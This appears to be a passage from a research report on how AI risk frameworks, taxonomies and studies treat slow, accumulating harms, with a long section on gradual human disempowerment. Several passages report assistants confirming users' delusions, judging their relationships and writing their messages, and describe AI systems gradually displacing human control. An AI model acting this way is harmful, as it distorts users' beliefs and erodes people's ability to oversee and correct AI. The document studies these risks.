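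A fixed baseline gets harder to use as it ages. Evaluators can take AI away from a control group, but people who have relied on it for five years may no longer search or write code as well as they did in 2021. If so, the control group will do worse than people in 2021 would have, and the model will seem to help more than it does. For the radiologists, the loss of skill is what evaluators want to measure, but a hospital can compare them with radiologists in 2021 only if it already has test scores from that year.

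OpenAI and Google may also consider how much risk a model adds to that from rivals' current models when they decide which safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. However, it must find that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google doesn't attach OpenAI's three conditions to this passage, and Stelling and colleagues lowered Google's score for a similar clause in version 3.0.

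One good argument for such comparisons is that withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already download an equally capable one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favours marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but only in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks adds far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The paper also warns that if companies count models that rivals have yet to release, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

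Even if companies count only models that already exist, small increases can add up. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year without AI. Several companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts up to 10% more attacks than there would be with the most dangerous model already available. Each release raises the number of attacks by 9%.

| Release | Attacks per year | Added by this release | Increase over the original 1,000 |
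|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,090 | 90 | 9% |
| 4th | 1,412 | 117 | 41% |
| 8th | 1,993 | 165 | 99% |
| 16th | 3,970 | 328 | 297% |

Every company follows its rule, but attacks almost double by the eighth release and almost quadruple by the sixteenth. Four companies that each released two models a year would reach the sixteenth release in two years. A fixed limit of 50% above the original number would stop the fifth release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that total risk could easily grow exponentially if existing models are the baseline. Capping the number of attacks each release could add would slow the growth but not end it. If no release could add more than 90 attacks a year, sixteen releases could still add 1,440 a year.

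A moving baseline is safer if it allows no increase in risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite GAMAB, a European transport rule named from the French for "globally at least as good", which forbids a new system from introducing more risk than the existing state of the art. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival has some of the same effect, since two companies that both kept it could not take turns weakening their safeguards. But the promise covers only safeguards, so a more capable model with slightly better safeguards could still do more harm.

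A comparison made on the day of release can also go out of date. Users can train a downloadable model further and weaken its protections, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends explicit triggers for retesting. Google compares each new version of its own models with the last one that had a full assessment, which may be several versions back, so a series of small gains can together justify a new assessment.

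## How risk taxonomies and registers record time

Evaluators can only build threat models for dangers that somebody has thought of. Risk taxonomies, systematic lists of what could go wrong, help them think of more. A taxonomy could also identify the dangers that take decades to develop, so that evaluators don't rely on a four-week test for them. But the only timing the largest taxonomy records is whether a risk occurs before or after an AI system is released.

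### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks drawn from existing taxonomies. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). In *The AI risk repository* (2026), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues count 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sort the risks into 24 types, such as fraud or loss of privacy, and record who or what causes each risk, whether it is intentional, and when it occurs.

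The code for timing has three values. Of the risks, 13% occur before deployment and 62% after it. The other 25% either span both phases or come from a source that gives no clear time.

"After deployment" begins on the day of release and never ends. An attack on the first afternoon and a dependence that takes thirty years to form therefore get the same code. So would all four of the hypothetical cases compared at the start, from the payment outage that lasts hours to the language that dies out over decades. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, an earlier version of the paper that they later updated to 1,612 risks, break the codes down by type:

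| Type of risk | Before deployment | After deployment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 0% | 94% | 6% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 0% | 74% | 26% |
| Concentration of power | 4% | 51% | 45% |

Cyberattacks and overreliance look almost identical under this timing code, although a break-in can take hours and overreliance may take years to do serious damage. The code works even less well for harm that has already happened. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies it to reported incidents, places nearly all of them after deployment and only 2% before.

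The code is so coarse partly because Slattery and colleagues adapted it from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who asked at what stage an AI system becomes dangerous. Knowing the stage helps an engineer decide where to intervene, but a system can become dangerous years before anyone is hurt.

The researchers also coded each risk as its source presented it, so they could not record a latency that the source did not state. They acknowledge that the database does not separate near-term from long-term risks. Some sources do contain information about speed. For example, a framework by Chin (2025), which the team added in December 2025, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Users can find that distinction by reading the source, but they cannot filter the database by timing. Separate fields for onset speed, latency and period of accumulation would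 fix this, even if many entries had to be marked "unknown".

### Five years for every type of risk

To rank the repository's 24 types of risk, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how severe the harm from each would be by September 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds and read one another's reasons in between. They chose a five-year horizon because it was near enough for experts to use visible trends and far enough away to include sudden jumps in what AI can do or how people use it.

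This horizon leaves out any harm that first appears in 2035, but it still includes some gradual harms. If companies and governments took no new measures, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from concentration of power at 18%, close to the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts evidently thought that a process without a single dramatic event could do that much damage within five years.

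Overreliance came 20th for severity but eighth when the experts named the three risks that worried them most. Both questions covered the same five years, so the horizon does not explain the gap. One difference between the questions is that experts rated severity only in areas they knew, while all of them answered the question about worry. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what concerned people, and that its levels may be easier to picture for an attack than for a gradual social change. If so, rating slow harms fairly would take both a longer horizon and a scale that describes them.

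### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's potential. Some definitions exclude slow harms. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in 2020 that an existential catastrophe has to be one decisive moment, so a series of smaller events would not count, even if together they added up to something terrible.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI, calls this the decisive view in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure software, surveillance and economic disruption. None of these harms threatens humanity by itself, but they interact and weaken the institutions that would normally limit the damage. Eventually they pass a critical threshold, and a shock that a healthier society would have survived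 causes an irreversible collapse. A related idea is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles.

If Kasirzadeh is right, it is a mistake to treat "ethical" or "social" risks as a separate and less serious subject. A researcher who studies surveillance may be studying part of an existential risk, and an evaluator who dismisses harms one by one because each is small will miss their combined effect.

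A defender of the decisive view can reply that the final shock is still a decisive event, and that the small harms could be what Ord calls "existential risk factors", conditions that make such events more likely or more damaging. This is partly a dispute about words, but the choice affects what evaluators examine. In the earlier example of thirty countries that stop training staff, an evaluator who looks only for the decisive event would study outages and overlook the loss of skills.

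The more serious objection is that societies repair damage. They pass laws, replace bad products and learn to spot scams, so small harms may never reach the threshold. Suppose AI adds *d* points of damage to a country's institutions every year, and the country repairs a share *r* of the existing damage each year. After *n* years the damage is

*d* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*) / *r*,

which approaches *d*/*r*. If *d* is 3 points and the country repairs 10% a year, the damage approaches 30 points. With a critical threshold of 20, the country passes it in year 11. If it repairs 20% a year instead, the damage never exceeds 15 points and the collapse never comes.

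Both countries have 3 points of damage after the first year, so an evaluator who measured only damage could not tell them apart. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast damage is repaired and whether the harms slow that repair. Manipulation and loss of trust would plausibly slow it, since people need reliable information and working institutions to repair anything else. Kasirzadeh's argument is strongest for those harms and weaker for harms like a steady level of fraud that banks can learn to block. It shows that accumulated harms could lead to catastrophe, but not how likely that is.

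### Sorting risks by urgency and consequence

Some schemes do use time to decide what to do about a risk. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from a Beijing-based international organisation, sorts risks by two properties. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The report recommends a different response for each combination:

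| | Localised consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and stop the harm from spreading | Test before deployment and keep ways to take over or shut down |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor for a long time and adjust early |

Gradual effects on jobs, education and independent judgement mostly belong in the bottom right. The report proposes tracking them across age groups and occupations, then using the results to change training, teaching and support for people who lose their jobs. It cites a Bank of Korea study that found employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Of those jobs, 268,000 were in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes in hiring, so even good monitoring may leave officials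 unsure what to adjust.

This scheme treats slow harms better than OpenAI's rule does, because a slow, repairable harm still gets a response, and a slow harm can become urgent when the time to intervene runs short. Radiologists' loss of skill would start in the bottom right and should move up once the last specialists who can teach the skill approach retirement. The conference recommends regular reviews for this reason. But it sets no numerical limits for either property, so two officials could put the same harm in different boxes, and neither would know what finding should move it to another.

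Classifying risks by urgency works less well for delayed harms. A software flaw that causes an explosion after fifteen years does no harm in the meantime and doesn't spread, so officials would probably call it less urgent and manage it routinely, even though the deaths would be irreversible.

### Acute and chronic risks in Britain

The British government covers acute and chronic risks in separate documents. The National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst case and estimate its chance of happening within five years, or within two years if it is a deliberate attack. The Chronic Risks Analysis, first published in July 2025, covers medium- and long-term problems that continuously wear down the economy, communities or national security.

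In the 2023 edition of the register, the government already classed AI as a chronic risk, while recognising that it could also contribute to acute ones. The chronic category suits a gradual loss of skills, where no particular date marks the start of an emergency, but it also meant that AI had no worst-case scenario or probability of its own. The government plans for acute risks, such as a power failure, through emergency services and exercises, whereas it expects to handle chronic risks through changes in policy.

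The division between acute and chronic risks also separates effects of a single technology. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital is classed as acute, while the hospital's growing dependence on AI is classed as chronic. But that dependence determines how many patients the attack would harm, so someone has to consider the two together.

### Three time scales for emotional harm

Researchers can also divide time more finely within one kind of harm. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, examine harms that AI systems do through people's emotions, and sort them into three tiers:

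- **Single-turn harm** comes from one bad output, such as a chatbot's reply that makes a personal crisis worse.
- **Multi-turn harm** comes from prolonged exposure, even if no single output is clearly wrong. One example is a teenager who died by suicide after a recommendation system had shown them more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content.
- **Long-term harm** changes the person, for instance their emotional judgement or what they expect from other people, often without their noticing.

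Existing safety tests mostly cover single-turn harm, because an evaluator can read one answer and mark it as acceptable or not. Multi-turn harm requires a judgement about the whole sequence. Long-term harm is harder still to evaluate, because the people affected may sincerely say that nothing is wrong. For example, someone who has come to find friends tiresome compared with a chatbot may think the friends have changed. Evaluators would need data on that person collected before the harm began.

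The boundary between the last two tiers is vague. Ifländer and colleagues call them qualitatively different but give no number of messages or months for either, and merge them in their summary table. "Turns" also measure exposure rather than calendar time. One user might exchange 200 messages with a chatbot in an evening and another over a year. An evaluator can simulate the 200 messages in minutes, but not the year in which the second user sees friends less often. Recording both the number of messages and the time they took would make the tiers much easier to test.

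### Listed risks and tested risks

A risk can appear in many taxonomies without getting a threshold at any AI company. In the version with 1,612 risks, 63% of the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed mentioned unfair discrimination, and 57% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Yet cyberattacks are among the most common threat models in company frameworks, while METR found unlawful discrimination in only two of twelve. Companies may still test for discrimination outside those frameworks, so their other publications also matter.

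For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources that appeared afterwards, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

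Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Google averaged 1.30 across the seven subjects, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Part of the gap between developers and third parties probably arises because the researchers searched for third-party work by subject. An outside paper on bias was in the sample because it evaluated bias, whereas a developer's report scored 0 on every subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, so a poor evaluation can still score well.

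Neither problem explains why developers' average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Each quarter included few models, but the researchers' wider analysis found the same decline. Developers had already shown they could report emissions, which are a cumulative harm, so a lack of methods can't be the whole reason. One of ten interviewees from organisations that develop models said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

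Even this study leaves out most slow harms. Reuel and colleagues examined properties that evaluators can often assess without knowing how people will use a model. They excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, because those depend on how people use the model. That limit is sensible for comparing hundreds of reports, but readers can't tell from the scores whether anyone has studied the radiologists or the thirty countries.

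Taxonomies can still help companies notice what they have left out. Slattery and colleagues recommend using the 24 types as a checklist for design reviews, which would at least make such gaps visible. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes plans to follow the expert survey with a check on whether developers and other large companies respond to the listed risks in proportion to experts' concern. But a checklist doesn't oblige anyone to run a test, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to evaluate the four risks it specifies. Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published list after the Code named it.

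## Gradual disempowerment, a threat spread over decades

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could slowly lose control over their future by handing more work and decisions to AI systems that do what their owners ask. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues set out the argument in January 2025. In their threat model, AI's abilities lead to a catastrophe that could include human extinction, without an attacker, a rebellious AI system or a single day on which the disaster happens. Evaluators usually look for at least one of these three.

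### The argument step by step

The argument has five steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need human labour and thought.
2. AI replaces that labour and thought a little at a time, because those who adopt it do better than their competitors.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.
4. A loss of influence in one of these areas speeds up the losses in the others.
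5. Eventually people may be unable to regain their influence, and in the worst case they may not survive.

The first step in the argument concerns workers' leverage over their government. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and fairly content, and unhappy workers can strike. *Position*, a version of the argument for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, which would have little incentive to represent its citizens. The same state could use AI to shape its citizens' culture and behaviour, making it harder for them to organise against it.

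*Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this could begin. A financial firm's AI traders beat human ones, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. These early adopters gain power, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI system and the share price collapses, because the system had the better strategy. Officials find that they don't understand the software behind public services well enough to change it. The AI systems pursue profit, votes or viewing time, as their owners asked, without scheming to deceive anyone, but these goals don't quite match what is good for people.

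The argument also does not require a sudden jump in AI ability. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. If organisations each year handed over 4% of the decisions people still made, people would lose half of their decisions in 17 years. At 20% a year, it would take about three years.

People who take the threat seriously disagree about how quickly it would unfold. Subramanyam Sahoo's scenario in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) covers about thirty years. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues but warns that "gradual" only means slower than a sudden AI takeover, and may mean a few years.

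### Owners and voters without jobs

People have influence through voting, buying things and owning companies, as well as through their labour. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic asked how shareholders would ever lose their purchasing power, and why no politician could win an election by promising to feed people instead of serving AI systems. The critic called these objections "very far from airtight", but the paper's argument is incomplete without an account of how people who legally own and govern everything stop being able to use that power.

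One of Kulveit's co-authors answered similar doubts with an analogy. Some monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a growing city, and human representatives honestly look after their interests. Companies and governments keep raising their bids for the land, and eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, then go broke paying rent.

Whether the analogy holds depends on what the monkeys own. A retired couple might receive $60,000 a year from shares and spend $20,000 on housing. If their income grows by 3% a year and housing costs by 8%, housing will take all their income by year 24. But if they own shares in the companies that are bidding up the land, their income might also grow by 8%, and housing would stay at a third of their income. Widespread ownership of AI companies would therefore answer much of the objection, but people who own nothing would have to rely on the government.

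David Duvenaud, another co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, doubts that relying on the government would work well. He told 80,000 Hours that people living on a basic income could get richer only by persuading the state to give their group more, and that many would feel forced to become full-time activists. They might also have to compete for resources with millions of simulated beings that seemed more sympathetic and morally superior.

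Oil states offer some evidence. Several authoritarian governments pay for their armies and police with oil money and need little from their citizens. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, but it was already one before it found oil, and it still taxes wages heavily. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its workers somewhat less, but there is no example yet of a country where the government hardly needs them at all.

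### How much AI can replace

The second step of the argument would fail if institutions always needed people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people, offers no prospect of a truly post-human bureaucracy.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. But Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so these results are weak evidence of what AI will be unable to do in twenty years.

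Partial replacement could also do a lot of damage. If a state needed only a tenth of its people, the other nine-tenths would have little leverage, although humans would still be in charge. Many critics think this extreme concentration of power is more likely than a world in which nobody has influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the risk from gradual disempowerment at about a tenth of the risk from extreme power concentration or from a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That figure is a guess, and the risks overlap, since a small group could take power during the slow decline and then lose it too.

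### The pace of human and organisational change

Kapoor and colleagues, who are starting a research organisation called STABL, regard AI as transformative but think that people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace of change. They reject two common views: that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle to changing society, and that existing professions and institutions are fixed and AI should be made to fit them. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

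Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. They want to find out whether regulators can make testing faster, instead of treating the delay as trivial or as a reason to stop thinking about the benefits.

If they are right about the pace, organisations are more likely to hand over 4% of decisions a year than 20%, and there is time to respond. But individuals can adopt AI much faster than institutions do. By late 2025, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. AI could therefore influence what people believe and value well before it runs their hospitals or ministries.

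This view is also in tension with the hope that slow institutions will protect people. Some of the delay in approving a drug is paperwork, and some of it is people deciding what risks patients should take. Removing both would speed up approval, but it would also take one more decision away from people. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to keep serving their purpose, so they would presumably want to keep the human judgement. In practice, the paperwork and the judgement may be hard to separate, especially if a country with faster approvals attracts drug companies.

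Kapoor and colleagues call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. Alignment is only one of the defences they favour. Kulveit and colleagues also think aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, though they describe a much darker future.

Resilience is especially relevant to gradual disempowerment, which no single model causes. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, humanity has historically been resilient because its many parts fail in different ways. If the hospitals, banks and ministries of thirty countries all relied on the same two or three models, they would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Governments could reduce that danger by keeping several suppliers and some staff who can work without AI. A developer's test of one model can't show whether governments have taken these steps.

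### Resistance along the way

People might fight back long before they lost control. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks most accounts of gradual catastrophe overlook this. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues alongside Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, and finds that both include only feedback that makes the danger worse. But workers also organise, voters change their minds, and some countries refuse a technology that others adopt.

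Jedlička borrows from the history of weapons the idea that a technology creates options but people decide whether to use them. He expects AI to provoke serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people will react to what they think is coming. If so, human power is unlikely to decline smoothly over thirty years. The decline might stop early or turn into a sudden crisis.

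Sahoo's scenario, a story set around 2049, suggests one way resistance could fail. In the story, the government responds with emergency relief when an industry visibly collapses, but nobody attends to the slower loss of people's role in the economy. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve what algorithms recommend. The story is not evidence, but a protest could plausibly win people an income without restoring any of their influence.

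Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early years. A general strike could shut down an economy in year 5, when it still needs its workers, but might barely affect it in year 30. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed if people recognise the problem while they still have leverage, but gradual losses are easy to overlook.

### Aligned advisers and competition

AI itself might help people notice that they are losing power. If everyone had a capable AI system that served their interests, they could ask it whether a new law or company structure would take away their influence. Shareholders and politicians have strong selfish reasons to ask. One of the main arguments 80,000 Hours lists against treating the problem as pressing is that advanced AI systems would help people deal with it once they had avoided the other dangers of AI. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also disagrees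 with Kulveit and colleagues about whether people would still lose power if they had AI systems representing their interests.

The co-author who described the monkeys accepts that good AI representatives are possible but doubts that they would solve collective problems. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. Or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another, while less capable ones refused any deal for fear of eventually losing power. The co-author is uncertain and says the answer depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

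Competition may also punish anyone who keeps people in charge. Take two companies of equal size. One hands every decision to AI and grows by 10% a year. The other pays for human oversight and grows by 8%. This is the cautious company's share of their combined size:

| | Cautious company grows 8% a year | Cautious company grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After 5 years | 48% | 44% |
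| After 30 years | 37% | 20% |

After thirty years, the company that grows by 8% a year is about ten times its original size. Competition eliminates it only if the larger company can buy it, undercut it or otherwise force it out. The argument is therefore more convincing for wars and winner-take-all markets than for ordinary business. Governments could also require every company to keep people in charge, so that none gained an advantage by leaving them out, but countries would then face the same problem in competing with one another.

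Some people would welcome a handover of control to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI system might govern better and even increase people's effective control. 80,000 Hours also accepts that some versions of a handover could look like a utopia. This objection counts against treating every delegated decision as a loss, but it counts less against concern about a handover that few people would have chosen or that they could not reverse.

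### When the loss becomes permanent

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also raises the question of why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. The answer depends on what makes the loss permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives two conditions: surviving people have lost meaningful influence, and have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. They could still be numerous and rich, and hold formal authority.

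The paper uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong and effective influence. A low score describes only the situation at the time, so it doesn't show how close the loss of agency is to becoming permanent. Two countries could both score 0.2 even if only the second is close to a permanent loss. The first might still train judges, engineers and civil servants who could take over from AI within five years, while the second closed its last training colleges ten years ago.

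This makes the last step of the argument the least certain. Societies have recovered from dictatorships and occupations, but the people who restored self-government usually still knew how to run a country. Responding to problems as they emerge works only if people keep that ability until they have finished responding.

### Where company frameworks and laws drop the threat

The existing instruments differ in how far they cover gradual disempowerment:

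| Instrument | What fits | Where the threat drops out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A permanent loss would be beyond remedy | No test before release closely tracks it, and a society that stayed rich would not meet the definition of severe harm |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The loss could destabilise global systems | No AI system commits sabotage |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Google considers society's ability to govern AI | It does so for stolen research models, while manipulation requires an attacker |
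| EU Code of Practice | Companies must consider concentration of power and assess loss of control | Every model still obeys its owner, and a company may decide that its own model poses no systemic risk of concentrating power |
| California and New York laws | Very little | There is no single incident and no listed act |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | They can show whether a model could do people's work | They can't show whether people keep their influence |
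| Expert survey by Saeri and colleagues | It includes loss of human agency | It counts only harm by September 2030 |
| World Internet Conference's scheme | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment | No specified finding requires anyone to act |

OpenAI's rule about speed and remedy would not exclude gradual disempowerment. The threat would also meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm if people starved, but not if they lived comfortably without any say in their future.

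The EU's Code comes closest to covering gradual disempowerment, but each company assesses its own models. If twenty companies each supplied 5% of the AI systems that replaced human decision-makers, any of them could reasonably say that withdrawing its model would change little.

Researchers have included the threat in lists of catastrophic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers "gradual loss of control", which it classes as unintentional and involving many AI systems. In its example, AI takes over so many jobs that people can no longer afford basic necessities. The paper concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. A capability threshold at one developer could therefore address only part of the risk, though developers have unusually good data on how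 people use AI.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has used some of that data to look for disempowerment in individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Douglas and Duvenaud, who helped write the original argument, were also on the team.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Conversations seldom reveal what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write all of a user's romantic messages, which the user sends unchanged.

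One AI model first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical work. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The initial filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that showed moderate or severe signs.

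| Finding | Share of conversations | Number a day, if people have 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | About 0.3% | 300,000 |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. The researchers found no clear case of a user who had adopted value judgements that were not their own, but they warn that users may not notice such a change or may not return to the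 chat to mention it.

Sharma and colleagues also applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose that summer but fell again at the end of the period. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started giving feedback. New models may also have contributed, but the increase was too gradual for their release to explain all of it.

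Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. They also rated conversations highly when they had adopted distorted beliefs, and poorly when they had acted against their values, which they often regretted. User ratings would therefore be a poor early warning of distorted beliefs. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, the preference model Anthropic used in the study, which scores answers for training, neither strongly rewarded nor strongly penalized disempowering answers.

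All these rates are per conversation, and the researchers couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next. If every user had ten conversations a week, each with an independent 0.076% risk of being a severe case, about a third of users would have at least one severe case in a year. If the same cases all came from users who had one in every conversation, about one user in 1,300 would be affected. A policy would need to change the assistant's ordinary behaviour if the risk were spread across all users, but would call for help aimed at a small group if the risk were concentrated there.

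The study also leaves out most of the economic part of Kulveit's argument. Sharma and colleagues don't count a loss of skill as disempowering unless the skill is essential for seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. By that definition, radiologists who could no longer read X-rays might not count as disempowered as long as the AI system was right. A company could also replace its whole accounting department with AI through polite, accurate, technical conversations, and the study's filter would probably remove all of those conversations.

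Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two kinds of disempowerment. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it. If what they produce with AI doesn't reflect their values, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone. Testing this would require comparing their work over years, rather than counting worrying chats in one week.

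### Economic and political indicators

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the influence of humans and AI in the economy, culture and politics. Duvenaud has described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index that would track how much agency people lose over time. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure specific harms and benefits of AI and to study how it disrupts labour markets.

Existing statistics such as labour's share of national income, the part paid to people for their work, could help track gradual disempowerment. But a fall from 60% to 30% over thirty years would average only one percentage point a year, which normal ups and downs could hide for a while. The figure also wouldn't measure people's influence as owners and voters, and it might stay high if millions of people earned good salaries for approving AI decisions they didn't understand.

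The share of government revenue that comes from wages is closer to the mechanism in *Position*, because it shows how much a state depends on its workers. Norway's history suggests that a fall in this share doesn't necessarily mean citizens are losing control. A fall would be more worrying if governments also became less likely to do what most voters wanted.

Researchers could count how often officials in a ministry overrule an AI system. If the rate fell from 8% to 1% over twenty years, the system might have improved, or the officials might have lost the ability to judge it. Researchers could tell the difference by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and checking whether anyone caught it, provided someone outside the ministry could still recognise one.

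A single index would also hide who has the influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point about its own scale from 0 to 1. A country could score 0.5 because everyone had lost half their influence, or because half the people had lost all of it. In the second case, the people who still had influence could have good reasons to oppose restoring it to the others.

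## What trials lasting weeks or months show about effects on users

To learn whether conversations with a chatbot change people, researchers have to question the same users repeatedly, and preferably assign them to systems at random. A count of worrying conversations, like the one by Sharma and colleagues, can't show this. Several teams have now run such studies on political opinions, loneliness and attachment to chatbots, but there is much less evidence on lost skills.

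### Harms that no single answer reveals

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety work suffers from "trajectory neglect", meaning that evaluators focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, and so underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. In their example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and contains nothing prohibited, so a reviewer would approve every one. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep confirming the same story, until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

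The argument draws on research into social media. Moderators mostly check posts one at a time, but a feed also determines which posts people see, how often and in what order. It can therefore show someone only a narrow range of opinions even when every post is acceptable. People whose expressions of moral outrage got a positive response were also more likely to express outrage again. An AI assistant might strengthen such feedback loops because it writes each reply for one person, whereas a feed mostly selects from what others have written. The assistant may also remember earlier conversations and can advise the same user on work, shopping and relationships. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and don't claim to have shown that assistants have larger effects than feeds.

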